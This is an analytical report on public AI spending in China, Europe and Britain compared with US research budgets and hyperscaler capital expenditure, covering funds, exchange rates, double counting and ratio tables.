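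Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund money went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. If the funds had received all 6.44 trillion yuan and invested a tenth of it each year, AI would get about 161 billion yuan a year at that share. If they had received only a third of their targets, as in 2018, AI would get about 87 billion. Both estimates are on the high side, because the funds have already spent part of the capital and "AI-related" covers many ordinary technology firms.

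In January 2025, two ministries set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan. Spread over ten years, that is 6 billion yuan a year, or just under $1 billion. Later that year, the government launched a separate venture fund with 100 billion yuan, which it hopes will attract a trillion yuan from regions and private investors. Counting the trillion as state spending would overstate the national government's contribution tenfold.

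Money can also pass through several funds before it reaches a company. The 100 billion yuan fund invests in three regional funds of 30 to 47 billion yuan each, and those invest in smaller funds, typically under private managers. Adding the sizes of all the funds counts the same yuan at each level. Some of the money may also have to be repaid. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing, so an investment can resemble a loan.

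### The 400 billion yuan estimate for 2025

Bank of America expected capital expenditure on AI in China to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025. According to Fintech News Hong Kong, the government would provide up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion by Tech Wire Asia's conversion) and large internet companies up to 172 billion yuan, with the rest coming from telecom operators and special-purpose bonds.

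The figure is about seven times the upper end of the 2018 estimate, but that estimate covered research. KrASIA's *China's AI spending could hit RMB 700 billion* reports that most of the total was for data centres and energy infrastructure. The figure was also an "up to" forecast, and the later official record may differ. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure and the Pentagon's request for computing are better US comparisons than federal research grants.

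The boundary between government and company spending is also uncertain. Local governments in China issue special-purpose bonds to pay for public projects, so the 400 billion yuan may not include all public money. If the total was 700 billion yuan and both upper limits held, the bonds and telecom operators together would account for 128 billion.

Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing forecast that the big technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the three state telecom operators would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News. Bank of America's figures leave no more than 300 billion yuan for the same companies. If both the Renmin figure and Bank of America's total were right, only 110 to 210 billion yuan would remain for the government. The Renmin researchers and Bank of America may have assigned the same state-backed data centres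 to different owners.

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom earn money from their customers and can pay for data centres without money from a government budget. The Star's *China Unicom boosts computing power investment in 2025 amid AI rush* (2025) lists state-owned operators, private companies and local governments as separate sources of AI investment. An estimate of taxpayer funding should exclude the operators' own money, but an estimate of the computing that the state could direct should include their data centres.

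Investment figures also overstate how much computing is in use. Wang reports that many data centres built since the 2023 boom have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity. Officials and investors have scrapped more than 100 projects.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), government agencies were drafting the plan, and state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites. Tom's Hardware reported that at least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers and that the sites would form a single network by 2028.

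Spread over five years, the 2 trillion yuan averages 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year, less than Meta's capital expenditure in 2025. This matches the top of Bank of America's estimate for government investment that year, but the match isn't independent confirmation because the 2 trillion yuan figure was already public when the bank made its forecast. Trivium China, a research firm that calls the sum "peanuts", traces it in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) to January 2025, when officials said that new guidelines for data infrastructure would lead to about that much investment over five years.

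The two versions differ on who pays. In January 2025 the officials were referring to total investment. In 2026 Bloomberg's sources said most of the money would come from government debt and state funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital, according to The Edge Singapore. They also said discussions were at an early stage and details could change. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia* reports in its summary that the 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

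Official figures since then are larger, but they don't confirm a state budget of 2 trillion yuan. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, gave 4 trillion yuan as the expected direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030. It said companies would provide most of the money, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan in new direct* (2026). *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (Liu, 2026), a report from the same press conference, attributes the figure to calculations by unnamed "relevant institutions", and the commission didn't present it as its own target.

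In September the industry ministry published a plan for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure of all kinds by 2030 (Ma, 2026, *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*). The table gives yearly averages over five years and converts them at 6.8 yuan per dollar, about the mid-2026 rate.

| Figure | What it covers | Total, trillion yuan | Per year, billion yuan | Per year, $ billion |
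|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, January 2025 | Data infrastructure, total investment | 2.0 | 400 | 59 |
| Bloomberg's sources, June 2026 | AI data centres, mainly state money | 2.0 | 400 | 59 |
| Planning agency, July 2026 | Computing networks, mainly company money | 4.0 | 800 | 118 |
| Industry ministry, September 2026 | All information infrastructure | 3.8 | 760 | 112 |

The last two rows must use different definitions. Information infrastructure normally includes mobile and broadband networks as well as data centres, yet the ministry's total is smaller than the planning agency's figure for computing alone. The ministry may count only the telecom industry's investment and leave out internet companies. Adding the two figures would almost certainly count many data centres twice.

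Subtracting company spending from the 4 trillion yuan doesn't reveal the state's share either. The total averages $118 billion a year, less than the $140 billion Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend on all capital projects in 2026. The planning agency must therefore be counting a narrower kind of investment than Moody's, or expecting less investment.

Spending on electricity can also inflate the totals. Bloomberg's sources said that including power-grid upgrades could raise the 2 trillion yuan plan to at least 5 trillion. In July the planning agency put investment in new power grids alone at more than 5 trillion yuan. Most of a national grid serves homes and factories, so an AI estimate should include only the part that supplies data centres.

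In October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the network. A week later President Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion of computing, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) describes a late November roadmap that set a goal of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips. Liu reports that the national supercomputing network's state-backed core site in Zhengzhou already has 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips in operation.

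China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. The industry ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, which China would reach around the end of 2027 at the latest growth rate. Either officials expect growth to slow sharply, or the target is too low to guide estimates of future spending.

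### Converting yuan into dollars

Dollar figures for Chinese spending change with the exchange rate, even when the amount in yuan stays the same. Press reports converted Bank of America's figure of 400 billion yuan to $56 billion at the 2025 rate of about 7.1 yuan per dollar. At the rate of about 6.7 in Ma's September 2026 report, the same sum is worth $60 billion.

The choice between market and purchasing-power exchange rates matters far more. Converting at the market rate gives the number of dollars the yuan would buy, while converting at the purchasing-power rate gives the number needed to buy the same goods and services in the United States. Because many prices are lower in China, the purchasing-power rate for the whole economy is roughly 3.5 yuan per dollar. Using it instead of the market rate of 6.8 nearly doubles every Chinese figure.

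Converting yuan to dollars by purchasing power suits salaries and construction, which have local prices, but not imported chips, for which Chinese buyers pay world prices. Suppose a city spends 10 billion yuan on a data centre, with 65% going to servers and networking and the rest to the building. That is worth $1.5 billion at the market rate and $2.9 billion by purchasing power. Converting the equipment at the market rate and the building by purchasing power gives $2.0 billion.

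If the city's Chinese chips and other domestic equipment did only half as much work per dollar as equipment available in the United States, the data centre's value in computing terms would halve, back to about $1.5 billion. The market exchange rate is therefore a reasonable first choice for converting spending on AI infrastructure, but a research budget that mostly pays salaries is worth more than that rate suggests.

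### Low, middle and high estimates

The final table gives yearly estimates for about 2025. Each research figure is the 2025 science budget multiplied by an AI share based on the 2018 estimate. The low figure uses the lowest share, the middle figure uses the midpoint of the range, and the high figure uses double the highest share. These figures include presumed defence research but not the PLA's purchases of finished systems.

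For investment, the low estimate covers only the national AI fund, while the middle and high estimates use the calculations for all guidance funds. For infrastructure, the low and middle estimates come from subtracting the Renmin figure for companies from Bank of America's range. The high estimate is the bank's upper limit for the government. Telecom operators and special-purpose bonds could add as much as 128 billion yuan to that estimate.

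| Type | Estimate | Billion yuan | $ billion, market rate (6.8) | $ billion, purchasing power (3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Low | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Research | Middle | 53 | 8 | 15 |
| Research | High | 171 | 25 | 49 |
| Investment | Low | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Investment | Middle | 87 | 13 | 25 |
| Investment | High | 161 | 24 | 46 |
| Infrastructure | Low | 110 | 16 | 31 |
| Infrastructure | Middle | 210 | 31 | 60 |
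| Infrastructure | High | 400 | 59 | 114 |

The three types overlap, so their sum isn't a total for Chinese public AI spending. A guidance fund can buy a stake in a company that uses the money to build a data centre, and a state laboratory can record spending on computers as research. The $4.2 billion that US agencies reported for fiscal 2025 falls within the range for Chinese research spending, so public data don't show which government spends more on AI research.

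## Counting European public AI spending

Europe has no yearly count of public AI spending like the one NITRD makes for the United States. The money comes from the EU budget and the national budgets of the 27 member states and the United Kingdom. The EU's main research programme was spending roughly €1.5 billion a year on AI in 2025, and the French and German AI strategies together averaged about €1.1 billion a year. The €200 billion InvestAI initiative of February 2025 is mostly private pledges and targets. By late 2026 the EU had committed €1 billion of its budget to InvestAI's main project, a group of very large data centres called AI gigafactories.

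### The EU budget

The EU's current seven-year budget runs from 2021 to 2027. Most of the money labelled as AI comes from Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe, which helps companies and public bodies adopt digital technology. The European Commission, the EU's executive, planned to invest €1 billion a year in AI from the two programmes, or €7 billion over the period, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024).

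The auditors found that the EU initially underspent on AI by €600 million because Horizon Europe's 2021 start was delayed, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

In October 2025 the Commission said it wanted to double Horizon Europe's annual AI investment to more than €3 billion, according to Science|Business' *AI in Science strategy will bring “structure” to spending*. The latest yearly figure, inferred from that goal, is about €1.5 billion, which is already above the old target for both programmes together.

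Figures for European public AI spending are hard to check because Horizon Europe has no budget line for AI. Its AI projects are spread across health, climate, industry and other subjects. Digital Europe has an AI line, but it covers only that programme's spending. Regional development funds also pay for AI projects but record them under broader digital categories.

In 2024 the auditors recommended that the Commission label AI funding the same way across the EU budget. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of EU AI funding for the think tank Open Future, reports that the Commission refused, citing the cost and the burden. An analyst who wants a total must therefore combine several databases that define AI differently or not at all.

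Announcements can also make existing funding look new. In October 2025 the Commission launched a strategy to spread the use of AI in industry and public services, and ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported that it "mobilises €1 billion". Warso and Keseru point out that in 2018 the Commission had already set a target of €1 billion a year from the same programmes. Adding the 2025 announcement to the existing programme budgets would count that money twice.

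### National budgets

Member states have the main responsibility for supporting AI. The European Court of Auditors surveyed all 27 national authorities, and only nine of the 20 countries that replied had a multi-year target for public AI spending.

France and Germany announced the largest sums. France planned €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022 and another €1.5 billion for 2022 to 2025. Germany set aside €3 billion for 2019 to 2025 and added €2 billion in 2020. Both plans have now ended. These figures are planned spending, and the governments may have spent different amounts.

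In its June 2025 spending review, the British government announced £2 billion for its AI action plan. The review covered investment budgets for four years, so this averages about £500 million a year.

| Source of money | Period | Total | Average per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | 2025 | – | about €1.5 billion | implied by the plan to double it |
| Germany | 2019–2025 | €5.0 billion | €0.7 billion | strategy total |
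| France | 2022–2025 | €1.5 billion | €0.4 billion | strategy total |
| Britain | 2026–2030 | £2.0 billion | £0.5 billion | spending review |

The three EU rows add up to about €2.6 billion a year. That sum leaves out Digital Europe and 25 member states and mixes plans from different years, so it gives only the order of magnitude. The British figure is also incomplete, because a research council can fund AI from its ordinary budget without counting the grant towards the action plan.

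Britain also pays to take part in Horizon Europe, which it rejoined in 2024. If a British university wins a Horizon grant for AI, the grant counts towards the EU programme's AI spending, while Britain's contribution counts towards its own science budget. A European total should include only one of them.

### Why one official estimate is €69 billion

The Commission and the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that the EU invested €257 billion in AI in 2023, of which €69 billion was public (OECD, *Measuring AI investment*). The public part is more than 25 times the €2.6 billion above.

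Most of the difference comes from the definition. The estimate covers not only research but also the pay of computing specialists and university teachers, company training, computers, software, brands and design. For each item, the OECD takes total spending from national statistics and multiplies it by a share meant to represent AI. For teachers' pay, the share is the proportion of university programmes that are about AI. For research, the share is derived from patents and publications.

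Suppose a country pays its university teachers €10 billion a year and 3% of its degree programmes are in AI. The method counts €300 million of that pay as AI investment, although no minister or parliament approved an AI budget of that size.

Skills make up 41% of the €257 billion and research 13%, according to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*. If public money had the same mix, public AI research would come to about €9 billion. Research's real share of public spending is probably different, since governments pay most teachers and companies do most of the training.

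The estimate can't be used to judge old targets either. In 2018 the EU set a goal of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment. The OECD describes that goal as largely met in 2023, but its estimate is almost 13 times the goal. The EU must have had a much narrower kind of investment in mind.

The OECD also puts spending on AI research, including research by companies, at about €10 billion each in Germany and Britain and €90 billion in the United States. The US government's AI research budget is around $4 billion, so most of the American total must be private, and the British €10 billion is a poor guide to what the British government spends.

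### What the €200 billion consists of

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced the €200 billion InvestAI initiative at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Three quarters of the money was private. According to Fortune (2025), a group of more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the AI developer Mistral, said international investors had "earmarked" €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years. Spread evenly, that is €30 billion a year, about half of Meta's capital spending in 2025.

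The companies that made the pledge asked the EU to delay parts of its AI law by two years and to simplify its rules, and Warso and Keseru read the pledge as depending on such changes. By June 2026 neither the companies nor the Commission had published how they would distribute the money. Some of it may also be investment that would have happened anyway, but nobody can tell without a list of projects.

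At its launch, InvestAI had no identified new money from the EU budget. Von der Leyen said the EU would "top up" the private money with €50 billion. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) assigned €20 billion of this to a fund for gigafactories and did not break down the other €30 billion. The first EU contributions were to come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. Member states could add money from their regional development allocations, which also come from the EU budget.

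The €20 billion fund was still unsettled more than a year later. In December 2025 the Commission signed an agreement to cooperate on it with the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, and the bank's venture-capital arm, but the agreement did not specify any contributions. A January 2026 regulation then allowed the EU to support gigafactories through EuroHPC, the joint body that already bought supercomputers for the EU and its member states. The regulation gives EuroHPC up to €4.12 billion of EU money for all its activities, so not all of it should be counted as gigafactory funding.

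### What had been committed by late 2026

In July 2026 EuroHPC invited companies to bid for up to seven gigafactories. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that €10 billion is expected to come from public money and €20 billion from private investors. Most of the public money depends on a budget that the EU hasn't adopted.

| € billion | First phase | Second phase | Total |
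|---|---|---|---|
| EU budget | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Participating states, at least | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Private investors, expected | no split | no split | 20 |
| Total | – | – | 30 |

The first €1 billion comes from the current EU budget. The other €4 billion requires the next budget, which starts in 2028, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The €1 billion is a maximum. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that in the first phase, four projects can each receive up to €100 million of EU money and three larger ones up to €200 million each. EuroHPC will spend less if it selects fewer than seven projects.

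The states' share was even less certain. In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the smaller projects to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay "very regrettable" and hoped that projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported that the deadline for the larger projects then moved to 30 December. So at the start of December 2026, EuroHPC had not selected any projects.

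Payments will come later because the EU and the states will promise to buy computing time from private companies, which will finance the sites themselves. In American budget terms, the obligation would come when EuroHPC signs the contracts in 2027, and the outlays would mostly follow once the sites open. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects the sites to open within 18 months of selection. European government outlays on gigafactories in 2026 should therefore be close to zero.

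The €1 billion is 5% of the planned €20 billion fund, 2% of the €50 billion top-up and 0.5% of the €200 billion. Companies may already be investing money that they included in their InvestAI pledge, but the €1 billion is the only part of InvestAI that an outsider can trace to a firm EU commitment for gigafactories.

The €10 billion of public money is also hard to reconcile with the EU's own rules. The EU may promise purchases worth at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the states must at least match that. To use all €5 billion of EU money, the seven sites would need about €29 billion of computing equipment, not counting buildings or power connections. The Commission estimates that a whole gigafactory would cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, or €28 billion to €35 billion for seven.

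If computing equipment accounts for 65% of the cost, as it does at Alphabet, a €30 billion programme would spend €19.5 billion on equipment, and the EU could contribute only €3.3 billion. So either the sites will cost well over €30 billion, or the EU will pay less than €5 billion.

The Commission has said that the EU and the states would cover 34% of a project's costs, but industry participants cited in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* say the money applies only to the AI chips. Computing equipment makes up 65% of the cost, so 34% of that part would be about 22% of the whole project.

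### "Mobilised" and budgeted money

A "mobilised" sum differs from a budgeted one because it counts all the investment that officials hope a programme will lead to, including loans and money from other sources. EU announcements often use such sums because many EU programmes exist to attract private investors.

Suppose the EU sets aside €100 million to cover possible losses on €500 million of loans from the European Investment Bank, and companies add €1.5 billion of their own. Officials could announce that the EU had mobilised €2 billion. The EU budget would show €100 million, and if the borrowers repaid their loans, the EU might lose none of it.

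The gap between committed and projected money can be far wider. The EIB and its venture-capital arm have committed €1.25 billion to the second round of a fund for fast-growing technology companies, in which AI is one of several priorities. They hope to raise €15 billion for the fund over its lifetime and project up to €80 billion of total investment once other investors join. That projection is 64 times the committed sum, according to the figures in Warso and Keseru.

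To turn a mobilised figure into a budget figure, an analyst has to subtract private money, loans and anything that depends on a future budget, then check whether the remainder was already in an existing programme. For the gigafactories, this reduces €30 billion to €2 billion, made up of €1 billion from the EU and at least €1 billion that the states still have to confirm. None of the EU's part is clearly additional to the 2021–2027 budget.

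### Counting a shared project once

The EU and national governments often fund the same project and each report it, so adding their figures together can count the same spending twice. EuroHPC's rules make this double counting worse, because a member state can pay its "national" share with money from EU regional funds or the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

A hypothetical AI computing centre costs €200 million. EuroHPC pays half from the EU budget. The host country pays the other half, using €60 million from an EU regional fund and €40 million of its own tax revenue.

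| Where the project appears | € million |
|---|---|
| EuroHPC's announcement of the whole project | 200 |
| EuroHPC's EU budget | 100 |
| The country's AI strategy | 100 |
| The EU regional fund's accounts | 60 |
| Sum of the four | 460 |
| Actual cost | 200 |

Adding the four figures gives more than double the actual cost, which is €200 million. Leaving out the announcement still gives €260 million, because the national strategy and the regional fund both include the same €60 million. The EU budget provides €160 million and the country provides €40 million, although the country's strategy shows €100 million.

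The same risk affects real totals. In its InvestAI statement, the European Commission described €10 billion of support for AI factories, which are smaller sites, as the world's largest public investment in AI. The EU and its member states share the cost, so the sum already includes national money. Warso and Keseru describe the €10 billion as an upper limit for supercomputing and AI factories combined from 2021 to 2027, including some private money. In a later presentation, EuroHPC JU put investment in the AI factories at €2.6 billion.

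Horizon Europe may create another overlap. In October 2025 the Commission proposed using €600 million from the programme to give researchers and start-ups access to gigafactories, according to Science|Business. If that money becomes part of the EU's gigafactory contribution, it will count towards both the gigafactory total and Horizon Europe's AI spending.

The private owners of a gigafactory will also record its construction as capex. Adding that capex to what the EU and the states pay for computing time would count the same spending twice, just as adding a lab's rent for computing to a hyperscaler's capex would.

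### Defence

European defence budgets have grown quickly, but it is hard to show how much of the increase has gone to AI. Defence spending by EU countries rose from €343 billion in 2024 to an estimated €381 billion in 2025, according to the European Defence Agency. If 1% of the extra €38 billion had gone to AI, AI would have received €380 million, about as much as France's civilian AI strategy provided in a year.

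The European Defence Fund spends about €1 billion a year on joint military research and development, including AI for drones, surveillance and battlefield decision-making. Warso and Keseru say AI's share of the fund is growing, but the EU doesn't label AI spending consistently in any of its programmes, so no reliable yearly figure for that share exists. Even if half of the fund went to AI, that would be only about €500 million a year.

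A smaller scheme, the Defence Equity Facility, has €175 million for 2024 to 2027, or about €44 million a year. The European Defence Fund provides €100 million of the €175 million, so adding the two budgets together would count that money twice. The facility invests through private funds in companies whose technology has both military and civilian uses. Its rules don't mention AI, but several of the private funds look for AI companies. Officials expect the facility to mobilise €500 million.

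Among the three largest national budgets, France's has the clearest AI figure. The French defence ministry planned to spend about €2 billion on AI between 2024 and 2030, or nearly €300 million a year. That plan predates the 2025 budget increases, so it doesn't show whether any of the new money went to AI.

Britain decided in March 2025 to spend at least 10% of its defence equipment budget on new technologies, including drones and AI. That spending should therefore grow with the equipment budget. But the Ministry of Defence could meet the target by buying drones with little AI in them, so the 10% has the same weakness as the Pentagon's autonomy heading.

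Germany has raised its defence budget the most in absolute terms, but the budget has no single heading for AI. Estimating how much of it goes to AI would require going through the budget contract by contract, and the estimate would still omit secret contracts.

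## Putting the figures on one basis

On a common basis, the US government's open spending on AI research was about 1% of the four largest hyperscalers' capex in 2025, and it will probably be about 0.6% in 2026. All the open government AI spending counted here, including computing and purchases, was between 30% and 63% of what OpenAI alone spent on computing in 2025. The second share is much larger because it includes more types of government spending and compares them with one lab's computing costs rather than four companies' capex.

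### Years, currencies and budget stages

Company capex grows so fast that shifting the period by three months changes it a lot. The four companies spent 84% more in the summer quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to Fitzgerald. Federal research spending changes slowly, so converting the federal figures to calendar years is safer than converting capex to fiscal years. Calendar 2024 combines three quarters of fiscal 2024 with one quarter of fiscal 2025, which raises federal AI research only from $3.9 billion to $4.0 billion.

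The conversions use 6.8 yuan per dollar and round rates of $1.15 per euro and $1.35 per pound. Keeping the same rates every year prevents currency swings from looking like changes in spending.

The combined table excludes budget requests, with one exception. The White House request for fiscal 2026 sets the low end of American AI research spending for 2026 because there is no enacted total. It also affects the low end for 2025, since fiscal 2026 includes October to December 2025. The high end assumes that agencies kept AI research spending at its fiscal 2025 level. A separate test below uses the Pentagon's requests for drones and autonomy.

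### Research, computing and bought systems

Research here means grants and laboratory work. Computing means government-funded data centres, supercomputers and chips. Bought systems are AI products and services that agencies purchase for their own work, such as software that searches satellite images.

The table leaves out Chinese guidance funds because they buy stakes in companies, which fits none of these headings. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a study by the security company Recorded Future, put their AI investment at $16.7 billion a year. That average is slightly too high because it divides everything the funds invested from 2000 to 2023 by only the years since 2013, when most of the deals took place.

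Two counts of US government AI purchases differ. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, finds $0.8 billion of federal AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024. The Brookings keyword search gives an average of $2.9 billion a year between September 2023 and March 2026. Stanford HAI counts only the money that agencies committed after AI first appeared in a contract, while the keyword search counts whole contracts. The Brookings period also ends 15 months later, and spending may have been higher in those months.

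For research, Stanford HAI counts $5.1 billion of AI grants in 2024, more than the $4.0 billion NITRD reports for all federal AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) accounts for about $1.9 billion of Stanford HAI's total, although it tagged only $825 million of its fiscal 2024 spending as AI. Stanford HAI probably counts the full value of each grant, while the NSF counts only the AI part.

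| $ billion, calendar years | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: research | 3.4–4.0 | 4.0–5.1 | 3.8–5.3 | 2.8–5.3 |
| US: computing | 0.2–1.9 | 0.2–1.9 | 0.2–1.9 | 0.2–1.9 |
| US: bought systems | 0.9–1.0 | 0.8–2.9 | 0.8–2.9 | 0.8–2.9 |
| China: research | 3–22 | 3–24 | 3–25 | 3–27 |
| China: computing | 0–59 | 0–59 | 16–59 | 16–59 |
| China: bought systems | 0.4–1.6 | 0.4–1.6 | 0.4–1.6 | 0.4–1.6 |
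| Europe: research | 2–10 | 2–10 | 3–10 | 2–10 |
| Europe: computing | 0.4–1.6 | 0.4–1.6 | 0.4–1.6 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Europe: bought systems | 0.1–0.7 | 0.1–1.3 | 0.1–1.3 | 0.1–1.3 |
| Four US hyperscalers: all capex | 154–155 | 241–251 | 359–416 | 720–740 |
| Four US hyperscalers: AI part | 0–88 | 96–143 | 237–261 | 504–592 |

Rows that repeat the same range use a single estimate, so they don't measure growth. The low figure for American computing is the spending that agencies tagged as AI in fiscal 2025, which the research row already includes, and the high figure is all their spending on high-capability computing. The high figure for American research in 2025 and 2026 is NITRD's figure plus 27%, which was the gap between the two counts in 2024.

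The figures in the Chinese research row are based on the assumption that the science budget grew by 6% a year, its average rate since 2018. The estimates of Chinese public computing start in 2025, so the two earlier cells give a range from zero to the 2025 maximum. The figures for Chinese purchases cover only the armed forces.

In the European rows, the high research figure comes from the OECD's broad estimate, and the computing figures are seven-year totals spread evenly across the years. The figures for European purchases come from Stanford HAI, which used contract ceilings because the notices seldom give actual payments. The low estimate for purchases assumes governments spent 8% of those ceilings, the share in the latest Brookings study.

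The capex totals are the most certain figures in the table. Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025, all within 4% of Fitzgerald's totals. The amount spent on AI is much less certain before 2026. For those years, the range is between the increase in capex over its 2023 level and 57% of total capex, the share CreditSights estimated for 2025. For 2026, the range is 70% to 80% of the total.

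### Three ratios

The next table compares each government's spending in 2025 with the same three private figures: total capex of $416 billion, the AI part of that capex, and the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| 2025 | US | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI research / total capex | 0.9–1.3% | 0.7–6.0% | 0.7–2.4% |
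| Public AI computing / AI capex | 0.1–0.8% | 6–25% | 0.2–0.7% |
| All public AI spending / OpenAI's computing bill | 30–63% | 121–535% | 22–81% |

The usual headline figure is public research spending divided by total capex. A science ministry can use it to judge whether public research is keeping pace with the industry. Public research has not kept pace in the United States, where the ratio fell from about 2.2% in 2023 to 1% in 2025 even though research spending rose. But the ratio is almost no help in judging whether a government could train a frontier model, because research grants mostly pay for people and projects, not large clusters.

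The computing ratio is the better guide for a government that wants to know how far it depends on companies for machines. The US government spends less than 1% of what the four companies invest in AI computing. The ratio is higher for China, especially when measured against its own industry. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate from the investment firm Capital Group that large Chinese technology companies spent $57 billion on capex in 2025, and Moody's put the figure at $65 billion. Chinese public spending on AI computing was therefore between a quarter and all of what these companies spent on capex.

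Comparing a government's whole AI spending with one lab's budget shows whether the state already handles sums of the size a frontier lab needs. The ratio in the table is somewhat too high because OpenAI's computing bill leaves out salaries, but the bill also includes the cost of serving customers, which lowers the ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training. Half the bill is $8 billion, and the US government's open spending on AI that year was between 60% and 126% of that amount.

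A lab can put billions of dollars into one cluster, while government research agencies spread their money across thousands of teams working on separate questions. Stanford HAI counted 22,364 federal AI grants between 2013 and 2024, with an average value of $710,000.

The single-lab ratio also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. As a share of that figure, US public AI spending falls to 8–20%, and Europe's to 5–26%. China's range is 39–175%, so it is no longer clear whether its government outspends one American lab.

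### How far the American ratio moves

The headline ratio for 2026 compares $4.2 billion of research with $730 billion of capex, the middle of the October forecasts. The table changes one choice at a time, then combines the changes. It uses the whole $13.4 billion autonomy request for fiscal 2026, although Congress may have granted less. For secret AI spending it uses the $13 billion ceiling, but the true sum could be a tenth of that.

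| US ratio for 2026 | Public, $ billion | Private, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open AI research, all capex | 4.2 | 730 | 0.6% |
| Counting only the AI share of capex (75%) | 4.2 | 548 | 0.8% |
| Adding drones and autonomy | 17.6 | 730 | 2.4% |
| Adding the secret upper bound | 17.2 | 730 | 2.4% |
| All three changes | 30.6 | 548 | 5.6% |

The ratio of public to private spending depends much more on what counts as public spending than on the AI share of capex. Leaving out non-AI capex raises the ratio by a third, while adding either drones or secret programmes to public spending roughly quadruples it. All three changes together raise it almost tenfold, but the companies would still spend 18 times as much as the government.

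The drone money has the weakest case for inclusion because most of it was for vehicles, while the secret money could pay for large clusters. Without the drone money, the generous version of the ratio is 3.1%.

Adding the Pentagon's $112.1 billion in AI and autonomy requests for fiscal 2027 would give 16%, but this would compare one year of capex with mostly multi-year funding that Congress may never approve.

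### Whether research and capex are comparable

A critic could object that the headline ratio compares unlike things. A research budget pays for new knowledge, while most private capital spending pays for machines that serve customers. A government would look weak in this comparison because it doesn't run a search engine or an advertising business, even if its AI research were just as good.

Evidence on how companies use their machines supports the objection. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and products such as Instagram's post and advertisement selection systems.

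If all five labs used half of their computing for research and training, as OpenAI did, that work took up about a fifth of the world's AI computing. A fifth of the four hyperscalers' AI capex in 2025 is about $50 billion. Federal AI research spending is roughly 8% of that, compared with 1% of their total AI capex. This estimate is rough because it applies one lab's division of computing to all five and a worldwide share to four American companies. But it suggests that the 1% figure exaggerates the gap in research effort several times over.

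The usual reply is that the same machines can be used for training. A chip that handles users' questions today can help train a model next month, and a whole data centre can pass from one company to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents, estimates that a lab with a million of them could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and that Google owned about five million at the end of 2025. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models can need far more computing power, but diverting even a small part of such a fleet would matter more to frontier training than another year of research grants.

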